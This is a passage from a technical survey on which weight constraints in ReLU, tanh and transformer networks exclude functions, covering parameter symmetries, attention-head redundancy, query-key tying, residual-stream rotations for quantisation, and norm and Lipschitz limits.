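| incoming weights of length 1 | same width | up to 3 more neurons |
| length 1 and bounded biases, on a bounded region | same width | up to 5 more neurons by Qin and colleagues' construction |
| equal incoming and outgoing lengths | same width | same width |

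### Harmless constraints can clash

Two constraints that each exclude no function can exclude some when imposed together. In the network y = abx, fixing either a = 1 or b = 1 excludes no function, but fixing both leaves only y = x. Likewise, a ReLU neuron has only one scale to adjust, so if its incoming parameters must have length 1 and its outgoing weights must have the same length, its output cannot be made steep.

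An existing limit on the weights causes the same difficulty. Suppose no parameter may exceed 10 in size. A single neuron can then compute 10·ReLU(10x), but shrinking the incoming weight to 1 would require an outgoing weight of 100. Under such limits, Deng and colleagues use rescaling to move every parameter setting onto certain faces of the cube of permitted parameters. One way is to scale up each neuron's incoming parameters until one of them reaches the limit. The outgoing weights shrink, so they stay within the limit.

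### A test by counting

Counting free parameters is often enough to show that a constraint excludes functions. On any finite list of inputs, a ReLU network's outputs are piecewise polynomial in its parameters, and such a map can't raise the dimension of a set. So a constraint made up of finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities must exclude functions if it leaves fewer free parameters than the functional dimension.

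The ReLU network with layers of width 784, 100 and 10 has a functional dimension of 79,410, which is 100 less than its number of parameters. Requiring each hidden neuron's weights to have unit length imposes one equation per neuron, which removes 100 dimensions and leaves exactly as many as the functional dimension. Forcing any 101 weights to zero leaves 79,409 free parameters, one fewer than the functional dimension, so it must exclude some functions.

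If the same layers use tanh neurons, no dimension of the weight space is redundant, so even restricting each neuron's incoming weight vector to unit length excludes some functions. For instance, one tanh neuron with an incoming weight of 1 or −1 can't compute tanh(2x).

The count must include any operation applied to the network's outputs. Classifiers often end in a softmax, which turns outputs z₁, …, z₁₀ into probabilities by dividing each e^zᵢ by the sum of all ten. Adding the same amount to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged, a symmetry that Zhao and colleagues list. A designer can therefore subtract the tenth output's weights and bias from those of all ten outputs, which sets the tenth output's 100 weights and its bias to zero without changing any probability. Requiring these 101 zeros excludes no function because the probabilities depend only on nine differences between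 outputs, which a network with nine outputs can compute. With the softmax included, the functional dimension is 79,309 instead of 79,410.

A constraint that removes no dimensions can still exclude functions. In a tanh network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, flipping signs can make every incoming weight positive, or every outgoing weight positive, without losing any functions. Requiring both also removes no dimensions, but it leaves only increasing functions, which excludes −tanh(x). *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) shows that the functions that need all n hidden neurons form n + 1 disconnected pieces, one for each possible number of neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights have the same sign. Requiring all the weights to be positive keeps only the piece where this number is n.

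### Why exact zeros exclude functions

Forcing a single weight to zero in the 784-100-10 ReLU network without a softmax excludes some functions, even though it leaves 79,509 free parameters, more than the functional dimension.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The graph of f has two folds, along the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0. Two neurons can produce both folds only if each makes one. A neuron's fold runs at right angles to its incoming weights, so those weights must be nonzero multiples of (1, 1) for one neuron and of (1, −1) for the other. The outgoing weights can't be zero either, or a fold would vanish. All six weights are therefore nonzero in every two-neuron network that computes f.

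The general proof needs two facts. The first is that reordering and rescaling preserve the number of zero weights. Reordering only moves weights around. Rescaling, in the notation of *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), multiplies the weight from neuron u to neuron v by λᵥ/λᵤ, where λᵤ and λᵥ are positive, so a nonzero weight stays nonzero and keeps its sign.

Some functions determine the weights up to reordering and rescaling neurons, and the weight settings that compute them are called identifiable. By Grillo and Montúfar's theorem, every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open region of identifiable settings. Settings with a zero weight lie on finitely many hyperplanes, which can't fill an open region, so the region contains an identifiable setting with no zero weights. Every other setting for the same function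 is a reordered and rescaled copy of this one, so it has no zero weights either. A constraint that requires even one zero weight therefore excludes this function.

Choosing the positions of the zeros after seeing the function helps with some functions, but not with an identifiable one that has no zero weights. The proof covers the function's entire fibre, so it rules out a zero in any position. A requirement that 90 per cent of the weights be zero therefore also excludes the function, even if the pattern of zeros can be chosen to suit it.

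Deng and colleagues proved that if a single sufficiently smooth formula rewrites every parameter setting without changing any function, it can only apply a fixed reordering and positive rescalings, so it cannot turn a nonzero weight into zero. This result doesn't cover methods that apply different rules to different networks, as sorting does, but identifiability implies that those can't create zeros either.

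Whether a constraint excludes any function depends on both the activation function and the width. Without a ReLU, mixing can turn hidden neurons that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ into neurons that compute x₁ and x₂, which creates two zeros without changing the network's function. A ReLU network with a third hidden neuron can compute f with more zeros than the constraint requires, but the constraint then excludes other functions that need all three neurons. How far extra width can compensate for sparsity is a separate question.

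### Testing a new constraint

1. Fix the terms of the comparison: which inputs count, whether the output passes through a softmax, and whether the constrained network may have more neurons.
2. Look for a recipe that uses the network's symmetries to bring any setting into the permitted set. Check neurons with zero weights separately, and make sure that later steps don't undo earlier ones. If the recipe always works, the constraint is equivalent.
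3. If no recipe turns up, count the free parameters that remain. If there are fewer than the functional dimension, the constraint is restrictive.
4. If the constraint passes the count, look for a property that all settings of some function share and that the constraint forbids, such as having no zero weights. Finding one proves the constraint restrictive.
5. If none of this works, the question is still open.

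Suppose that every hidden bias in the 784-100-10 ReLU network must be −1, 0 or 1. For each hidden neuron with a nonzero bias, we can divide the bias and incoming weights by the bias's absolute value and multiply the outgoing weights by the same number. This meets the constraint without changing the network's function, so the constraint excludes no function at the same width.

Suppose instead that every hidden bias must be exactly 1. This leaves 79,410 free parameters, which passes the counting test, but rescaling can't make a negative bias positive. According to Grillo and Montúfar, hidden symmetries in networks with one hidden layer come from exact coincidences. So for a typical setting with a negative hidden bias, the only other settings that compute the same function come from reordering and rescaling the hidden units. These all have a negative bias too, so the constraint excludes the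 function.

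## Which attention weights in a transformer are redundant?

Each attention head in a transformer has four weight matrices, which affect its output only through the product of the query and key matrices and the product of the value and output matrices. Weight changes that keep these products fixed account for about 1 per cent of the dimensions of parameter space in the language model GPT-2 small. Removing the query matrix excludes almost no functions in some simplified transformers, but using one matrix for both queries and keys excludes many.

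### What an attention head computes

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. In GPT-2 small the vector has 768 entries. An attention head mixes information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector x, written as a row, by three matrices Q, K and V, which have 768 rows and 64 columns. The results are the token's query, key and value, with 64 entries each. The score of token n for token m is the dot product of m's query and n's key, divided by √64 = 8:

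score(m, n) = (xₘQ)(xₙK)ᵀ/8 = xₘ(QKᵀ)xₙᵀ/8.

A softmax turns the scores for token m into positive weights αₘₙ that add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix O, which has 64 rows and 768 columns:

output(m) = Σₙ αₘₙ xₙVO.

The attention scores depend on the weight matrices Q and K only through QKᵀ, and the output depends on V and O only through VO, just as y = abx depends on a and b only through ab. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each layer adds up the outputs of its heads.

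### The symmetry of each pair

Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix A, and replace Q by QA and K by K(A⁻¹)ᵀ. The product stays the same:

(QA)(K(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QAA⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

In a head with two dimensions, for example, the query (2, 3) and the key (4, 1) have the dot product 8 + 3 = 11. If we add the first entry of every query to its second, and subtract the second entry of every key from its first, these vectors become (2, 5) and (3, 1), and their dot product is still 6 + 5 = 11.

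The value and output matrices have the same redundancy as the query and key matrices, since (VB)(B⁻¹O) = VO for any invertible B. No nonlinearity separates the two matrices in either pair, because the softmax acts only after the query-key scores are computed, and averaging the values is linear. A ReLU between two layers rules out most such transformations.

Each of these invertible matrices has 64² = 4,096 free entries, and each head has two of them. For GPT-2 small, ignoring biases, that makes

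12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

redundant dimensions, about 1 per cent of its 124 million parameters. The heads of a layer can also be in any of 12! orders, which removes no dimensions.

Some biases are redundant as well. If a head adds a bias b to every key, each score for a query q changes by q·b/8. This amount is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. Setting every key bias to zero therefore excludes no function. Because the attention weights sum to 1, a value bias b always adds bO to the output, and the layer's output bias can absorb it. GPT-2 small has 9,216 biases of each kind.

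### Rotary encoding and shared keys

Attention scores as defined above take no account of word order. GPT-2 supplies it by adding a position vector to each token's vector at the start, which leaves the symmetries of the heads alone. Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. The score becomes

score(m, n) = xₘQ·R(m − n)·Kᵀxₙᵀ/8,

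where R(m − n) splits the 64 dimensions into 32 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance between the tokens.

The matrix R now stands between A and A⁻¹, which cancel only if A commutes with every R. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this limits A to rotating and rescaling each of the 32 pairs separately. That takes two numbers per pair, so the query-key symmetry shrinks from 4,096 dimensions per head to 64. The value-output symmetry keeps all 4,096. A model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small and rotary encoding would have 599,040 redundant dimensions of this kind, about half as many as without rotary encoding. Its key biases would also affect the output, because the rotation makes their contribution differ from token to token.

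Many models also save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. A change to the shared key matrix then preserves the attention scores only if every query matrix in the group gets the same compensating change. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that this leaves one independent score-preserving rotation per group instead of one per head. If the 12 heads of a layer shared four key matrices, and the layer had no rotary encoding, its query-key symmetry would have 4 × 64² = 16,384 dimensions instead of 49,152.

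### Are there any other symmetries?

For a single attention layer, the list of redundancies is complete apart from exceptional cases. A 2025 theorem covers attention without rotary encoding, assuming that all of a head's matrices have full rank (here 64) and that no two heads in a layer have the same product QKᵀ. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and applying invertible matrices to each pair turns one layer into the other. Tran and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for rotary encoding, with the smaller set of matrices A.

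Their proof subtracts one layer from another that computes the same function. Multiplying out the softmax denominators leaves a sum of exponentials that is zero for every input. Exponentials with different exponents can't cancel each other, so each head in one layer must match a head in the other. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) also proves that standard multi-head attention has no further symmetries under similar conditions.

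The exceptional cases resemble those of tanh networks. If two heads have the same QKᵀ, they compute the same attention weights, so the layer's output depends only on the sum of their VO products. One head's VO can then be moved into the other's without changing the function, as long as the result stays within the limit on rank.

Less redundancy means that the function set of attention with rotary encoding has more dimensions, but not that it contains the function set of ordinary attention. The smaller symmetry therefore doesn't establish Tran and colleagues' conclusion that rotary attention represents a "strictly larger" class of functions. For example, an ordinary head without position vectors can give nonzero scores that ignore position, but a rotary head can't. In a rotary head, such scores would have to equal their average over all distances, which is zero because the rotations average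 to zero.

No complete list exists for a whole transformer, as Tran and colleagues point out. The 1,179,648 dimensions in GPT-2 small are therefore a minimum.

### Replacing the query matrix with the identity

The query matrices of a layer's 12 heads, placed side by side, form one 768 by 768 matrix. In *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) studied the effect of fixing this matrix to the identity. The first head then uses the first 64 entries of each token's vector as its query, the second head uses the next 64, and so on.

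If a layer had a single head of dimension 768, Q would be square, and whenever it was invertible, the query-key symmetry alone could turn it into the identity with A = Q⁻¹. With 12 heads, each head's Q is 768 by 64, so A can turn at most one 64-by-64 block of it into the identity. Fixing the full query matrix removes 768² = 589,824 parameters per layer, but the query-key symmetry accounts for only 12 × 64² = 49,152 of them.

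The remaining redundancy comes from the residual stream, the running vector that each token carries between layers. Every attention layer, and the small feedforward network (MLP) that follows it, adds its output to this vector through a skip connection. If a transformer has no normalisation, we can multiply the whole stream by an invertible 768-by-768 matrix Θ without changing the model's outputs. To compensate, we multiply every matrix that takes the stream as input by Θ⁻¹ on the left, and every matrix that adds to the stream by Θ on the right. If Θ is the query matrix of one layer, that layer's new query matrix is Θ⁻¹Θ, the identity, and the embeddings and the other weight matrices have absorbed the old one.

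This works for any single layer, but the 12 layers have different query matrices and share one stream. Turning all the query matrices into the identity would require the stream to be multiplied by Θ₁ in the first layer and by Θ₂ in the second. The last matrix of the MLP could make this change if the MLP had no skip connection. With a skip connection, the layer computes MLP(z) + z, and the second term is still multiplied by Θ₁, so the MLP would have to add z(Θ₂ − Θ₁) to correct for this.

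Karbevski and Mijoski proved that, for almost all weights, a ReLU MLP of the same width can't supply such a correction when the required change is an invertible matrix. Exceptions occur when flipping the sign of some neurons' inputs happens to produce exactly the right linear term, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Adding two neurons per dimension would solve the problem, since they can compute any linear map. But these 1,536 neurons would need about 2.4 million weights per layer, four times as many as the query matrix.

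Their theorems for all layers therefore assume that there is no normalisation, and also one of the following:

- only the attention layers have skip connections;
- all layers share the same weights, so that one Θ serves every layer.

The theorems also assume that every query matrix is invertible. Almost all matrices are, but the combined query matrix is not if, for example, two heads have the same Q. The theorems therefore cover almost all parameter settings but leave open whether the constraint excludes a small set of functions.

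A standard transformer has both kinds of skip connection and different weights in each layer. It also normalises the stream, dividing it by a measure of its size. A general Θ stretches some vectors more than others, so the normalisation would divide by the wrong number. The constraint seems to exclude some functions here. Fixing 12 query matrices removes about 7.1 million parameters, but even without normalisation, the known symmetries (one change of basis for the stream, plus those within the heads and MLPs) have only about 1.8 million dimensions. Unless transformers have large symmetries that nobody has found, the remaining parameters are too few to represent every function that the unconstrained transformer can.

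The lost functions may not matter for language. Karbevski and Mijoski trained models of GPT-2 small's design, with normalisation and all skip connections, on about 29.5 billion tokens of web text. They measured the loss on new text, where lower is better:

| Model | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 124.4 million | 2.944 |
| identity queries | 117.3 million | 2.944 |
| standard, narrower MLP | 117.3 million | 2.955 |
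| standard, narrower stream | 117.9 million | 2.956 |
| identity queries, wider MLP | 124.4 million | 2.929 |

Removing the query matrices did not raise the loss, while saving a similar number of parameters elsewhere raised it slightly. The differences are small, though, and each figure comes from a single run. Karbevski and Mijoski also tuned the learning rate and halved the attention scores for the models with identity queries, but kept the usual settings for the standard models. Some of the advantage may come from this tuning.

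### Tying queries to keys

Setting Q = K in every head restricts the attention scores, even though it looks milder than fixing Q to the identity because the shared matrix can still take any value. The score becomes xₘQQᵀxₙᵀ/8, which is the dot product of two vectors computed in the same way. SS explains that the score of token n for token m therefore always equals the score of m for n, and that no token can have a negative score for itself. Setting a = b in y = abx rules out negative slopes for the same reason.

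In a single head, no choice of V and O can make up for tying Q and K. Suppose a sequence has two tokens, one with the vector x and the other with the zero vector, and there is no position encoding. The zero vector contributes nothing to the average, so the output at x is α·xVO, where α is the weight that x gives to itself. When x is tiny, both scores are near zero and α is about ½. As x grows in a fixed direction, α falls towards 0 if the head's self-score in that direction is negative. A tied head's self-score is never negative, so its α can only stay at ½ or rise. Tying also restricts layers with several heads, because by the completeness theorem a typical layer's function determines the product QKᵀ of each head, and most such products aren't symmetric.

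Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, compared this constraint with other ways of sharing matrices. They trained language models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

| Shared matrices | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.11 | |
| key and value | 5.27 | 3.1% |
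| query and key | 5.36 | 4.9% |
| all three | 6.41 | 25.4% |

Tying queries to keys hurt performance more than tying keys to values, though both remove the same number of parameters. The first gives each pair of tokens the same score in both directions. This may do limited harm in language models because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so each sentence uses only one of the two scores. The harm was clearer in reversing lists of digits, where direction matters more. Small models with tied queries and keys averaged 47.5 per cent accuracy on this task, against 52.9 per cent for standard ones. In image classification on CIFAR-100, the tied models did slightly better than the standard ones, with 44.7 against 43.0 per cent accuracy.

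Tying keys to values is also restrictive. The columns of K and V determine which 64 directions of a token's vector affect its key and its value, and setting K = V forces these directions to be the same. It also lets a model that generates text store one vector instead of two for each token in each head. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the constraint raised perplexity by 2.5 per cent. Kayyam and colleagues did not report a model of that size with tied queries and keys.

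They suggest that keys and values can share a matrix because the two matrices are already similar in trained models, with a cosine similarity of 0.73. This figure is hard to interpret because replacing V by VB and O by B⁻¹O changes the similarity between K and V but not the function. The figure therefore partly reflects which of many equivalent settings training reached.

SS proposes a compromise that halves the query and key parameters but still allows scores to differ by direction. Each head has one matrix, which produces that head's queries and the previous head's keys. The first head's matrix produces the last head's keys, so the heads form a ring. SS describes the resulting set of functions as smaller than the original in one place, but says in another that it may be unrestricted. For a single attention layer, counting parameters shows that the set is smaller. In the smallest models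 SS tested, which use rotary encoding, a standard head has 2 × 64 × 16 = 2,048 query and key parameters. Of these, 16 dimensions are redundant, which leaves 2,032, but the ring has only 1,024 parameters per head.

In small experiments, the ring often performed about as well as the standard design. Two-layer models of both designs classified 90.0 per cent of news articles correctly, and on a small character-level language task their losses were 1.715 for the ring and 1.705 for the standard model, a difference within the variation between runs. On a recall task, where the model sees pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one of them, results depended on width. With 4 heads and 8 pairs, the ring scored 95.6 per cent and the standard model 96.0. With 16 heads and longer training, the ring scored 8.3 per cent and the standard model 97.2. With 32 heads and 10 pairs, the ring scored 63.9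 per cent and the standard model 5.4. SS ran each setting only three times, and such swings may reflect failures of training rather than limits on what the models can represent.

### Rotating the residual stream

Normalisation rules out a general change of basis for the residual stream, but it allows rotations. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation doesn't change. Most models then multiply each entry by a learned constant. Once these constants are moved into the next matrices, any rotation of the stream leaves the function unchanged if the surrounding matrices compensate. For a stream of 768 dimensions, this gives 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 further redundant dimensions. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the entries, so only rotations that keep zero-mean vectors zero-mean pass through it directly.

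These rotations help to compress models. SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al., 2024) rotates the residual stream so that some of its coordinates matter little, then deletes the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Only the deletion changes the function the network computes.

Rotations also help with quantisation, which stores numbers in a few bits by rounding them to a grid. The largest entry of a vector sets the grid's spacing, so one outlier makes the rounding coarse for all the other entries. Rotating the vector (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (7.1, 7.1), which needs a grid 71 per cent as wide. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) traces this idea from QuaRot, which uses random rotations, to SpinQuant, which learns them.

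Bento and Seabra's own method, GaugeQuant, rotates the values within each head and doesn't rotate the residual stream. It learns the rotations in a short extra training run that penalizes large activations. The matrices V and O then absorb the rotations, which therefore add no computation at run time. GaugeQuant doesn't rotate queries and keys, because rotary encoding leaves only one free angle for every two dimensions of a head, which is too few to reduce outliers much. It also rotates the hidden layer of each MLP, but the activation function prevents the earlier weights from absorbing this rotation. The model therefore has to apply it at run time, which adds 3 to 5 per cent to the MLP's computing time.

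Before rounding, the rotated models had the same perplexity as models with the same extra training and no rotation, 9.56 for Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and 4.08 for LLaMA-2 with 7 billion. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised these figures to 27.69 and 13.22 without the rotations, but only to 16.76 and 5.45 with them. Weight settings that compute the same function can therefore differ greatly in how much rounding degrades them. But the perplexities come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens, and the rotations did not always help on other tests. When activations were also rounded to 4 bits, the rotations raised average accuracy on five reasoning tasks from 40.0 to 42.3 per cent for Qwen but lowered it from 60.9 to 59.4 per cent for LLaMA.

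## Does limiting the size of the weights limit the functions?

Limiting the size of some weights does not restrict the functions a network can represent if other parts of the network can restore the lost scale. In a ReLU network the next layer can do this, and a normalisation layer cancels the scale of the weights before it. If the limit covers every layer and nothing rescales the output, the network can no longer represent its steepest functions, but a classifier can still represent every decision rule it could before.

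### Which parts of a network can absorb scale

A single ReLU neuron c·ReLU(ax), with a and c positive, has slope ac for positive x. If a may not exceed 1, we can divide a larger a by some factor and multiply c by the same factor, which leaves the function unchanged. In a deep ReLU network, this rescaling can move all the excess into the output layer. Limiting the size of the hidden layers' weights therefore excludes no function, provided the output weights are not limited.

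If neither a nor c may exceed 10, the slope, ac, can't exceed 100. Weight decay penalises the sum of squares, a² + c². *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) uses this sum as an example of a quantity that rescaling changes while the function stays the same. For 16·ReLU(x), the sum is 257 if the weights are 16 and 1, but 32 if both are 4. Because a² + c² is never less than 2ac, capping the sum at 32 caps the slope at 16.

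Extra width compensates for a limit on the size of each weight, as it does for y = abx, but not for a limit on the sum of the squared weights, because each neuron adds at most half the sum of its own squared weights to the slope. Extra depth can increase the slope even when that sum is limited. Four weights in a row, each equal to √8, have squares that add up to 32 and a product of 64, whereas two layers with the same sum give a slope of at most 16.

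### Normalisation makes scale irrelevant

Batch normalisation takes a neuron's weighted sum for each input in a batch, subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. If the sums for two inputs are 1 and 3, the normalised values are −1 and 1. Tripling the weights changes the sums to 3 and 9 but gives the same normalised values. (Practical versions add a tiny constant before dividing, so the cancellation is very slightly inexact.) Any positive limit on the length of the incoming weight vector therefore leaves the network able to represent the same functions.

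It follows that weight decay can't make such a network's function simpler by shrinking these weights. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed that it changes the learning rate instead. Tripling the weights makes the gradient a third as large. A training step then moves weights that are three times as long by a third of the distance, so their direction turns one-ninth as much. For weights of length r and a learning rate η, the effective learning rate is

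η/r² for plain gradient descent, and about η/r for Adam, which adjusts for the size of the gradient.

When normalisation follows a layer, rescaling that layer's weights doesn't change the function. The gradient is therefore always at right angles to the weights, so every step makes them longer and, without weight decay, the effective learning rate keeps falling. Weight decay shortens the weights until the two effects balance. In van Laarhoven's experiments on small images, changing the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the test error once the weights were reset to length 1 after every step. The scale of the last layer's gains still matters, because no later normalisation cancels it. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) attributed nearly all of the improvement that weight decay brings on new data in batch-normalised networks to its effect on the effective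 learning rate. Without decay, that rate fell tenfold in the first 50 passes through the data.

In transformers, normalisation cancels only some changes in the size of the weights. It acts on the residual stream, so tripling everything that writes to the stream does not change the network's output, but tripling one query matrix triples that head's attention scores. Limiting the size of both the query and key matrices can therefore restrict how sharply a head focuses on one token.

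Even so, the effective learning rate explains much of what weight limits do in language-model training, according to *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026). *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) compares weight decay with fixing the norms (overall sizes) of the weights after each update. The fixed-norm model started behind the weight-decay model but finished ahead when the learning rate fell gradually along a cosine curve. It ended with a much higher loss than the weight-decay model when the learning rate stayed constant for most of training and then dropped. The constraint allowed the same functions under both schedules, so a limit on the functions can't explain why the ranking reversed.

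### Functions that only exploding weights can approach

Some functions lie just outside a network's function set. With two hidden ReLU neurons, consider

fₙ(x) = ReLU(nx) − ReLU(nx − 1)

for inputs between −1 and 1. The function is 0 up to x = 0, climbs to 1 at x = 1/n and stays there. As n grows, the ramp gets steeper and fₙ approaches a step that jumps from 0 to 1. The area between the ramp and the step is 1/(2n), which shrinks to zero. But a ReLU network is continuous, so it can never equal the step.

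A set is closed if it contains every limit of its members. Petersen and colleagues used steps like this one to prove that the function set of a fixed architecture is not closed when average error measures the distance between functions. Their theorem covers all the usual activation functions, and two or more neurons in the last hidden layer are always enough for it to hold.

If distance means the largest error at any input, fₙ no longer approaches the step, since every ramp is far from the step just to the right of zero. With most activation functions, the function set is still not closed. For example, n·tanh(x/n) approaches the line y = x on this interval, with an error of at most 0.0034 when n = 10, but no tanh network with one hidden layer equals that line. However, Petersen and colleagues proved that the function set of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is closed in this sense, and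 conjectured the same for deeper ones.

The weights have to grow without limit along these sequences. Rescaling can spread the slope of fₙ more evenly across the weights, but if no weight exceeds C, two neurons can't produce a slope above 2C², so reaching slope n takes a weight of at least √(n/2). Petersen and colleagues proved more generally that if all weights and biases stay within a fixed limit, the set of functions the network can represent is closed, and every target has a best approximation in it. The limit also removes functions. With weights of at most 10, the two-neuron network can't represent fₙ for any n above 200.

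This affects training too. If the data follow a step function, a two-neuron network with unlimited weights has no best setting, because a steeper ramp always fits better. Petersen and colleagues showed that when the target has no best approximation, the weights of networks that nearly minimise the squared error must grow without bound as the number of samples increases.

### How much weight a function needs

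If the network can have any number of neurons, the total size of the weights becomes the only limit. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out what this limit means for ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer. They define the cost of a network as half the sum of its squared weights, with biases free, and the cost of a function f as the smallest cost at which networks can match it or get arbitrarily close. The answer is

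cost of f = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total change in slope, with upward and downward changes both counted as positive. The other term adds the slopes at the far left and far right.

For a neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight c, half the sum of the squared weights is at least |ac|, with equality when the two weights are equal in size. We can therefore set every incoming weight to 1 or −1 and add up only the sizes of the outgoing weights.

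Suppose f bends at b. The network can make this bend with a neuron α·ReLU(x − b), which is on to the right of b, and a neuron β·ReLU(b − x), which is on to the left. Together they change the slope by α + β at b and add |α| + |β| to the sum of the output weights' absolute values. Since |α| + |β| is at least |α + β|, adding up all the bends shows that this sum is at least ∫|f″(x)| dx. At the far right only the α neurons are on, so the slope is the sum of the αs. At the far left only the β neurons are on, so the slope is minus the sum of the βs. The two end slopes therefore add up to the sum of the αs minus the sum of the βs, and the absolute value of this difference can't exceed the sum of the output weights' absolute values either.

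The larger of these two bounds is always attainable. If α and β have the same sign, the pair adds exactly the change in slope to the total weight size, and shifting weight between them adjusts the end slopes without changing that total. If that isn't enough, adding e·ReLU(x) − e·ReLU(−x) = ex supplies the missing slope and increases the total by 2|e|, which brings it exactly to the second bound.

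For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, a total change of 2, and the end slopes add up to 0. Half the sum of the squared weights is therefore at least 2. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) achieves this minimum because its four weights are each 1 or −1.

| Function | Total change in slope | Sum of end slopes | Cost | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
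| \|x\| | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| the ramp fₙ | 2n | 0 | 2n | 2 |
| zigzag with 100 bends and slopes of ±0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | at least 100 |

A budget on the weights therefore limits how much a function bends, but not how many neurons the network uses. The gentle zigzag needs no larger a budget than |x|, while a steep ramp with only two neurons can need an arbitrarily large one. A curve that follows x² between −1 and 1 and continues in straight lines needs a budget of 4, although only an infinitely wide network could match it exactly.

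Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons to fit the same ten points, with a small penalty on the weights. Both reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, with different functions. Joining the points with straight lines also achieves this minimum.

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) ext­ends the formula to several inputs, where the weight norm needed to represent a function depends on its higher derivatives. This norm is finite for a function of d inputs if all the function's derivatives up to order d + 2 exist and have finite integrals, so the condition requires more smoothness as d grows.

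### Norm budgets in deep networks

For deep networks, *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) limits the product of the layers' norms to at most K. A layer's norm is found by adding up the absolute values of each neuron's weights and bias, then taking the largest sum. In the product, a norm below 1 counts as 1, except in the last layer. The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a norm of 1 in its first layer and 2 in its second, so it needs K ≥ 2.

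Maiale and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the error with which such networks approximate smooth functions, for a wide range of activation functions. The lower bounds rest on a measure called Rademacher complexity. Give n inputs random labels of 1 or −1, find the network whose outputs match them best, and average the product of output and label. A function set that can fit every labelling exactly scores at least 1. For ReLU networks without biases and with inputs between −B and B, the score is at most

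(BK/√n)·√(2(L + 1 + log d)),

where L is the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. The width does not appear. With 10,000 images of 784 pixels, pixel values between −1 and 1, and one hidden layer, the bound is about 0.042K. The network therefore can't fit every random labelling unless K is at least 24, however many neurons it has.

A fixed norm budget also weakens approximation guarantees. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes that an earlier upper bound on the error does not shrink as the network grows if the norm budget stays fixed. This doesn't prove that the error stays large, since a better construction might achieve a smaller error.

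### Lipschitz constants and the absolute value

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest K for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K·‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. A function with a constant of at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz, and its output never changes by more than its input. Engineers want small constants because they limit what an attacker can achieve with a small change to an image.

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is hard, so the usual method is to bound each layer separately. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's constant. This bound can be loose. In *ExLipBaB* (2026), unconstrained ReLU networks trained on |x| mostly had true constants very close to 1, but the layer-by-layer estimate was too high by almost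 200 per cent on average.

Requiring every spectral norm to be at most 1 guarantees a 1-Lipschitz network, but it prevents a ReLU network from representing |x|, which is also 1-Lipschitz. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that if such a ReLU network has a slope of size 1 almost everywhere, it is linear. The slope is a product of one factor per layer, and no layer can increase its size, so every layer must preserve it to keep it at 1. A ReLU neuron that switches off removes the part of the slope that passes through it, but the function can't bend unless neurons switch on and off.

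With this limit on the weights, a network with one hidden layer can represent |x|/2 but no larger multiple of |x|. The neurons that are on for large positive x must produce the slope on the right, and those that are on for large negative x must produce the slope on the left. The limit allows the sizes of these two slopes to add up to at most 1.

Other activation functions avoid this loss. Anil and colleagues use one called MaxMin, which takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger and then the smaller value. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so no slope disappears. To compute |x|, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin turns them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 give

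|x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1. Anil and colleagues also proved that MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but their proof limits the row sums of the weights in most layers instead of the spectral norms.

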